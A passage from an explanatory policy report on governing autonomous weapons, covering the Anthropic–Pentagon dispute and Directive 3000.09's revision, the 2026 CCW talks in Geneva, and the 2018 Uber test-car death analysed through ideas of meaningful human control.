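On 27 February Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it. He allowed up to six months to switch to other products. The Arms Control Association called these measures unprecedented and coercive.

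Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. A federal district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused the company's request for a stay, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, undid the injunction. Both rulings settled only what should happen while the cases continued, not who was right.

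Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons concerned their reliability rather than autonomy as such. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Cummings wants a moratorium on generative AI in weapons for a similar reason. Better test results could in principle resolve Anthropic's objection.

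The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for every lawful purpose without a supplier's permission. The government explained its reasons most fully later, in the June presidential memorandum, which does not name Anthropic. The memorandum argues for an unbroken chain of command and orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on.

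This is a strong argument against letting a supplier switch off a system in the middle of a war. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight. It is a weaker argument against a supplier that announces in advance what it will not sell, since the Pentagon can then buy from another company. The Pentagon had contracts with three others, and it did not need to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic in order to buy from them.

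The Pentagon could also have replied that its directive already dealt with reliability, because no fully autonomous weapon could enter service without passing tests and, usually, a senior review. But Anthropic had no way to know how strict those reviews were, and the Pentagon could rewrite the rule or waive the review. A restriction in a contract would have bound the Pentagon while the contract lasted. Still, a company's policy is a poor substitute for a public rule, because the company can change its policy too, and a competitor may accept the terms it refused.

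The dispute over weapons concerned a possible future use. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be running Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The order for a new directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while ensuring that systems are reliable and commanders remain accountable. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

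The memorandum leaves open whether the senior review is an unnecessary barrier. It does not mention human judgement over the use of force, the directive's main phrase, but it does require AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can watch what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out any weapon that nobody can watch or recall, which would make it stricter than the existing directive. However, the Pentagon could easily get round it by arguing that correcting the software between missions is enough to satisfy "as needed".

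Other parts of the memorandum would help with certification. It sets a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI for national security, and it calls for a test range if Congress provides the money. Cummings has asked for both, though she wants governments to agree on the methods internationally.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026) was mainly concerned about American troops and their hosts abroad. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians there. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether allies had been told about autonomous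 weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm. His question about friendly fire also covered software that only recommends targets.

Gallego's argument is useful because it also applies to governments that have no sympathy for a ban. Even a government that cares only about its own military power has reason to want thorough tests.

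### Proposals in Congress

A directive is policy, so a defence secretary can weaken it without a vote in Congress. So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does. The Congressional Research Service describes laws that require the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The secretary must also report to the committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and tell Congress about any waiver.

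In June 2026 a Senate committee approved stronger measures as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The bill would also put some of the directive's testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons into law, and make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text does not explain what would count as human judgement.

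That omission matters less for the testing provisions, because Congress could check whether the Pentagon had followed them. A law that only repeated "appropriate levels of human judgment" would prevent a future secretary from changing or dropping the phrase, but the Pentagon would still decide what it means.

### Tan's tanks

Tan's article, published in July while the Pentagon was supposed to be working on the update, argues for clearer definitions rather than a new approach. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. May the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

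The swarm was semi-autonomous at launch because an officer had chosen a specific group of targets. But if the drones cannot distinguish the formation's tanks from any others, they will in practice be attacking a type of target within an area. The directive is more definite about this than Tan suggests, because its definition of a specific group expressly excludes a general class of target or a particular model of tank. If an attack no longer matches the commander's intentions, the directive requires the weapon to stop or request an operator's input. If jamming prevents that request, the weapon has to stop.

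It remains unclear how a drone would recognise that the situation had changed that much. One tank leaving a column of ten would not be enough. When all ten have moved and a few others may have joined them, the answer depends on how well the drones tracked each vehicle and how much time has passed. Tan is right that the Pentagon should give examples of such borderline cases, because a swarm that the Army classes as semi-autonomous never goes to the senior reviewers.

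Tan's other concern is software that plans attacks. The company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI programs would plan and carry out tasks in several steps and suggest courses of action to commanders. The directive applies to weapon systems, and a planning program may not count as part of one. Even if officials treated a tool like Maven as part of a weapon, the weapon would remain semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, as long as an officer picked each target from the tool's suggestions. Some of the most consequential uses of AI in Gaza and Iran would fall into this gap if the directive applied to them. Tan suggests that the update should explicitly cover planning tools. This seems more urgent than the case of the scattered tanks, because armies already use such tools on a large scale.

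### Whether there is a new directive

The 90-day deadline was 3 September 2026. Searches in early December found no new directive and no announcement of one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a directive without publishing it, in which case the defence committees should have been told within 30 days.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more such weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo of 30 November sets a target for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Many uncrewed weapons are not autonomous in the directive's sense, but the command is likely to send the reviewers more weapons that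 are, and to want quick answers.

### How close the directive is to certification

In several ways, the senior review already resembles the certification Cummings wants. Officials decide whether to approve a type of weapon before anyone uses it, based on tests that include enemy countermeasures. Their approval does not cover later versions with substantially different software, targets, surroundings or expected opponents.

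The biggest difference is that Cummings would compare a weapon with people, while the directive's standard does not. Officials could approve a weapon that mistook buses for troop carriers twice as often as pilots do, if it were meant for use at sea or in an empty desert and they thought the remaining risk acceptable. They could also reject a weapon that outperformed pilots, if its operators could not understand it well enough to exercise judgement. The directive is closer to Horowitz and Scharre in this respect.

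Another difference is that no outside body sets the standard. The Pentagon writes the rule, buys the weapon and approves it. The operational testing office that evaluates many of the larger programmes is separate from the armed services but still part of the Pentagon. The directive does not require the manufacturer to certify anything.

People outside the government can verify very little of this, though they can read the rule, at least in its 2023 form, and notice when its wording changes. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review. If the public hears of no approvals, it could be because nobody has proposed an autonomous weapon, officials have rejected every proposal, they have approved some in secret, or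 the services have classed their new weapons as semi-autonomous.

The last possibility is the hardest to check, because the decision that a weapon is exempt comes before any senior review. The Pentagon has to document that decision, but its working group can advise on it only if somebody asks. The people best placed to object may never see the file, and a service that wants a drone quickly has an obvious reason to describe it as semi-autonomous.

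Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who read the test results would learn how to fool the weapon. But the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviews, approves, rejects and exempts each year without revealing how any of them works.

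## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces. A rule that also bound their rivals would need an international agreement, and since May 2014 states have discussed one in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Over those years, looser phrases replaced "meaningful human control", although the drafts became more detailed. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to draw up an international instrument over the next two years, but they did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

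### Rules by consensus

The CCW is a general treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but the parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can stop the others from reaching an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The main argument for staying in the CCW is that it includes the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

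In 2017 the parties replaced the early informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which also adopts its reports by consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let states work on the content of the rules while postponing the hardest question, whether the rules would be law.

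Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, wrote a draft called the "rolling text" and revised it as states commented. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. He presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Such demands are predictable when decisions require consensus, because the most reluctant states have the strongest bargaining position just before the deadline.

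### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Suppose a commander wants to send a weapon like the Harpy to search a valley for enemy radars for six hours. How much the commander would have to know and do depends on which of the successive phrases applies.

"Meaningful human control" was already a major term at the first CCW meeting in May 2014, according to the Lieber Institute. The commander would probably know too little to meet Article 36's original test, since nobody has found a radar yet. The United States, whose own directive requires judgement instead of control, objected to the word "control", arguing that a focus on it "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges".

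In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained" (Work 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). This wording requires much less of the commander, who would have to answer for whatever the weapon hit but would not need any particular knowledge beforehand or any means of calling the weapon off. The law of armed conflict would still require precautions.

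The rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American word "judgement" with the campaigners' word "control". In a United Nations (2025) working paper, 44 states described growing agreement on this phrase. If the valley were empty desert, the commander might need only a recent survey and a limit on the weapon's flight. If it contained a town, the commander might also need live video and a way to abort. But the phrase does not specify who decides what the context requires, and a government would normally judge its own commanders.

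The effect of a requirement for human control depends on the measures that go with it. In their 2024 submissions to the UN Secretary-General, states listed measures including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and limits on its targets, area and duration. They also listed the ability to change the weapon's mission and to interrupt or deactivate it (Lieber Institute). Requiring the ability to interrupt or deactivate a weapon would rule out one that nobody can recall, so it matters far more to the commander than whether the control is called "meaningful" or "context-appropriate".

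By January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, In den Bosch had also moved the requirement for human control from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This favoured the maximalists, who regard human control as a legal principle in its own right.

The wording changed again at the final session, to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Use of the word "meaningful" had by then declined so much that one event held alongside the session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Red Cross still uses the old phrase, for example in the full title of its November statement, *Autonomous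 weapons* (ICRC, 2026).

Hours before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate said that its references to control and judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control", according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. On this reading, the commander could choose the valley, the six hours and the library of radar signals, launch the weapon and have no further involvement. Horowitz and Scharre would accept this only if the commander knew enough about the valley.

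### Which weapons the text covers

The final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) traces how the group arrived at this description.

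The test is what a weapon can do, as Crootof had wanted. In den Bosch recorded before the adoption that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function. Patriot in its automatic mode therefore seems to be covered, because it can kill an aircraft's crew, even though the Army used it in 2003 to stop missiles.

The text keeps the June draft's exception for a specific target or group of targets that people have determined. In den Bosch explained that the group must be one that the people responsible for the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not cover a class of targets from which the system chooses. This wording is clearer than Scharre and Horowitz's "specific groups", but it does not settle Tan's case of tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

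Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". A 2024 draft used "integrated combination", which Article 36 (2025) criticised because it could suggest that everything had to be in one physical unit. A later draft referred to "functionally integrated" components. In den Bosch thought the final wording meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, each attack may involve different parts, and people cannot always know in advance which combination will count as the weapon. Governments might then have to carry out legal reviews of sensors and analysis programs that are not weapons by themselves.

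Yet the definition probably leaves out the targeting software used in Gaza and Iran. If an officer approves each target, that counts as human intervention, so the weapon is not autonomous. An officer who approved a name after 20 seconds would still have to obey the law of armed conflict, but not the new requirement of control.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of new rules favour what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the design and use of the others. The CCW GGE's *Rolling Text* (December 2025) shows how this might work. It prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons, and it bars states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any that nobody could use lawfully, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures. It also prohibits weapons whose effects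 people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Other autonomous weapons are allowed, subject to the text's requirements on control.

These prohibitions add little, because the law of armed conflict already forbids the conduct they describe. They would still have some value if states agreed on how to apply them. For example, a commander who could not predict what the Harpy would hit near a town would have an explicit rule against launching it.

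Campaigners wanted the prohibitions to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, though it did not insist on that term. It objected that the draft imposed duties of control without making clear that weapons lacking such control should be illegal. If the draft imposed only those duties, a state could keep such a weapon and blame the commander who misused it.

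The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two limits that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It would also allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. This would rule out attacking a civilian bus that is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers.

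The Harpy could meet both limits if it attacked only military radars, but a drone that hunted for soldiers could not. An army might object that the limits would protect enemy soldiers even in a trench with no civilians for miles. The ICRC answers that some of those soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire weapons designed to find people.

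Earlier versions of the rolling text included the limit to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft did not. The ICRC asked states to restore the limit, while urging them to preserve the rest of the draft and begin negotiating a binding treaty in 2027.

### Supporters and opponents of a treaty

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference launch negotiations. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that the technology was advancing too fast to wait and that the law would be weakened if each country interpreted it in its own way. It also argued that another round of open-ended discussion would not resolve what the experts had failed to resolve.

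Many states support a treaty, but the number depends on the question. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in general, some of them outside the CCW. It counted 76 ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. Halfway through the Review Conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument. All these counts come from advocates, but even the lowest would have been enough if the CCW decided by majority vote.

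Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that human control is important. But Russia wants each state to choose the "forms and methods" of that control. Every government could then declare that it complied, whatever its commanders did. Crootof feared this outcome when she imagined three states endorsing the same phrase with different meanings.

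The United States has argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation, and that a computer might perform some functions better than a person (Lieber Institute). This is a reasonable objection to applying the same rule to the Harpy and a ship's defensive gun. It is less convincing as an objection to all binding rules, since a treaty could set different requirements for each weapon, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose.

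According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel had resisted binding rules, along with the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. This report has only that second-hand account of Israel's position. Israel makes and exports the Harpy, so it has a commercial and military interest in the outcome of the talks.

Other governments sought a compromise. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc. China had said in September that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

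### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia objected to the agenda on 16 November, the first day of the conference. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other states continued the talks informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc).

The seven states' proposal was not adopted. In the final hours, several countries that wanted a treaty, including Brazil and Austria, softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

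In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, says the parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The decision uses "elaborate" because some countries objected to the word "negotiate". A group of government experts will report back in 2028. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that the decision places the instrument under the law of armed conflict but does not mention legal force. The result could therefore be a treaty, voluntary guidelines or a mixture. Thoni expected the work to clarify which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate.

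Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could take a more pessimistic view. Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch's deputy arms director called it "disappointing".

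The campaigners have good reason to be disappointed, but the new mandate goes a little further than the last one. The experts previously had to produce elements of a possible instrument, and now they have to work on the instrument itself. They also begin with a text that all the parties accepted in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered that text a sufficient basis for negotiations despite its omissions. But Russia and the United States can still refuse a binding agreement in 2028, and the decision gives them no new reason to accept one.

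### Testing without a certificate

According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft that the experts discussed in the summer of 2026 required states to test autonomous weapons in realistic and varied conditions. It also required them to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. A separate paragraph dealt with legal reviews.

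States had argued over these requirements. Human Rights Watch complained in January that an earlier demand for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" had disappeared. The July draft again included all four qualities, and at the September session Mexico welcomed the inclusion of predictability, explainability and traceability, according to a United Nations transcript. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report emphasised a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. That would be a weak standard by itself, because a weapon that often hits the wrong vehicle could meet it as long as the crew knew this.

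The ICRC values testing because it helps make human control meaningful, which is close to Horowitz and Scharre's third component. Cummings's standard is stricter, because a weapon could be "adequately" reliable and still make more mistakes than a pilot. She also wants international test standards. Turkey insisted that the report not require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Inspectors could still learn a good deal by testing a weapon on a range, as Cummings suggests, but only if the state that owned it let them.

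No state seems to have argued in Geneva for certification in her sense. The American remark that computers may do some things better comes closest, and Russia's claim that autonomous weapons could reduce harm is similar. Both support her reason for allowing such weapons, but neither includes her condition that somebody first prove the claim in tests. Governments that want few restrictions have little reason to accept that condition voluntarily, since a failed test would keep a weapon out of service. Supporters of a treaty might welcome stricter tests, but those with moral objections to the weapons would not accept good test results as a substitute for human control.

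## The 2018 Uber test-car death and human control of automated vehicles

The Geneva talks concern only weapons, but automated cars raise the same question of what a person must do to stay in control of a machine that can kill. Philosophers have applied the idea of meaningful human control to both. The best-documented road case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash to fractions of a second. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source for this section.

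### What the software detected and why the car did not brake

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system and was testing it on an 11-mile loop through the city. The software did all the driving. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m., the car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour as Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road some way from the nearest crosswalk.

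The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. The software then kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
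| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she had been moving steadily towards the car's lane. When it kept one label long enough to detect movement, it predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow the traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's engineers had not programmed it to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

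The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, with the car roughly 75 feet away, it calculated that this would not work and that a collision was imminent.

The car still did not brake hard. The engineers had worried that false alarms could make it brake violently for no reason, so the software waited one second whenever avoiding a collision would take more than about three-quarters of the car's braking power. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the driver could take over, but the driver got no warning. If braking within that limit could still prevent the crash after the wait, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

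The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could recognise pedestrians. Uber switched this off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its simpler system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

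### The driver and the company

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last look down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet that drivers used to log events, but its records showed that she had not touched it.

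The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly. Vasquez only had to look through the windscreen to see her, unlike the crews in the Patriot shootdowns, who had to judge a radar symbol with almost no independent information.

Vasquez's inattention was also predictable. The NTSB calls it automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias and occurs when people stop watching a system because it so rarely fails. Like Hawley, the agency considered people "very poor" at watching for such failures. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times.

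Uber had made the problem worse. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the video, even though their few checks over eleven months had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The company had no safety division. It used motorised dummies to train drivers to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software was not designed to account for such pedestrians.

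The NTSB found that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, noting that drugs may have impaired her judgement.

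Uber's later changes show how much it could have done beforehand. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay before braking and made the software remember where an object had been. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and did not hit the pedestrian.

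### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. The county attorney's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another Arizona county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without explaining why, and sent the case back for a decision on other charges. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019). Billeaud and Snow (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, report that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

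The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest person takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

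A moral crumple zone is almost the opposite of an accountability gap, because somebody takes more than a fair share of the blame. The same accident can produce both if a court convicts the operator and finds no way to hold anyone else responsible.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had real control over the car, she broke a rule she knew, and looking at the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for that. But others decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, make the software wait for a second and have her work alone, and no one faced charges for those decisions.

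The nearest person does not always take the blame. The US military disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns, although British and American investigators knew who had been at the consoles. Elish's idea is best read as a warning about rules that require a responsible human. If a treaty required only that some identifiable person supervise each weapon, an armed force could comply by assigning a console operator who was easy to prosecute but unable to do the job.

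### The SAE levels and the three loop positions

Engineers and regulators usually describe automated cars by six levels, which the standards body SAE International first published in 2014.

| SAE level | Who drives | Nearest loop position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help. | In the loop |
| 1 | The system either steers or controls the speed, and the person does the rest. | In the loop |
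| 2 | The system does both, but the person must watch constantly. | On the loop |
| 3 | The system drives under certain conditions, and the person must take over when it asks. | Between on and out |
| 4 | The system drives within a set area or set conditions and needs nobody to take over. | Out of the loop |
| 5 | The system drives wherever and whenever a person could. | Out of the loop |

The SAE levels match the weapon categories only loosely, because they describe who drives, while the weapon categories describe who chooses the target. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a person still chooses an autonomous car's destination, and perhaps its route. If a destination counted as a target, a Level 5 taxi would be semi-autonomous, like a missile that finds its own way to a ship that a person has chosen. The taxi would be autonomous in the weapon sense only if it chose its own destination.

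Choosing a destination for a car also matters much less than choosing a target for a missile. Whoever picks the target makes the most important moral decision, because a missile is supposed to destroy what it reaches. A car is not supposed to hit anything, and nearly all the danger arises on the way to its destination. Nobody had chosen Herzberg as a target, and the closest parallel among weapons is the passenger train that reached a Yugoslav railway bridge in 1999 just as an American bomb was about to hit it.

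Level 3 has no good equivalent among the loop positions, because the driver may stop watching but must still be ready to take over. A weapon that requests instructions from its operator when conditions change would be similar, except that a weapon can often break off its attack while it waits, whereas a car at motorway speed has to keep driving.

The levels also describe what a system is meant to do, which may differ from what people have to do in practice. The NTSB considered Uber's car Level 4 by intention, because Uber was developing it to drive itself on mapped routes. But because the software was unfinished, Vasquez had to watch it as closely as she would a Level 2 car. Her job was to be on the loop, but she was out of the loop for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

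### The tracking and tracing conditions

Eighteen days before the crash, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published a more demanding test of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They developed the test with weapons in mind and ended the paper with a sketch of how it might apply to automated driving. Wood's comparison with a thermostat was partly a reply to this test.

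Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone with a severe phobia can fail the first requirement by seeing a strong reason to leave the house and still being unable to. Brainwashing can make someone fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

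The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A record of correct results is not enough to meet this condition, because the system must also respond this way if circumstances change. For example, one image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

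Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements. That person must be in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Even if they all mean well, the weapon is not under meaningful human control, because none of them meets both requirements.

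Neither condition requires a person to be close to the event or to act at the last moment. The reasons a system tracks may even be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and therefore guilty.

Uber's software failed to track the reason that mattered, which was to avoid running anyone over. It responded to labels and crosswalks when it should have responded to a solid object moving towards the car's lane, much as the classifier responded to snow. The software arguably did track another human reason, Uber's wish to avoid needless emergency braking, but the engineers had accepted the delay before braking only because they expected the driver to deal with real emergencies. With an attentive driver, the car and driver together would have responded to Herzberg even though the software alone did not, but the driver was distracted by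 a phone.

Whether the car met the tracing condition depends on how strictly one reads that condition. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the system as a factor. She also knew that preventing collisions was her job. On a lenient reading, she met both requirements, and the car was traceable to her. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want designers to find out whether people are "in practice able and motivated to do their part". On this stricter reading, Uber failed the condition whatever Vasquez knew, because it had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and seldom checked on her.

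The philosophers illustrate tracing with a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The Tempe crash can similarly be traced to Vasquez's decision to start the video and to the managers' decision to leave one person alone with the task. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's decision.

The conditions are more useful for identifying such earlier decisions than for setting a standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to choose a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, and that people may disagree about whose reasons count. For cars, they suggest counting traffic laws and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's interpretation of them.

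They also point out that people can improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. Tempe did this on a small scale after Herzberg's death. The median she crossed from had decorative brick that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced it with rocks. The Red Cross's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians follows the same logic, although an army cannot redesign a battlefield.

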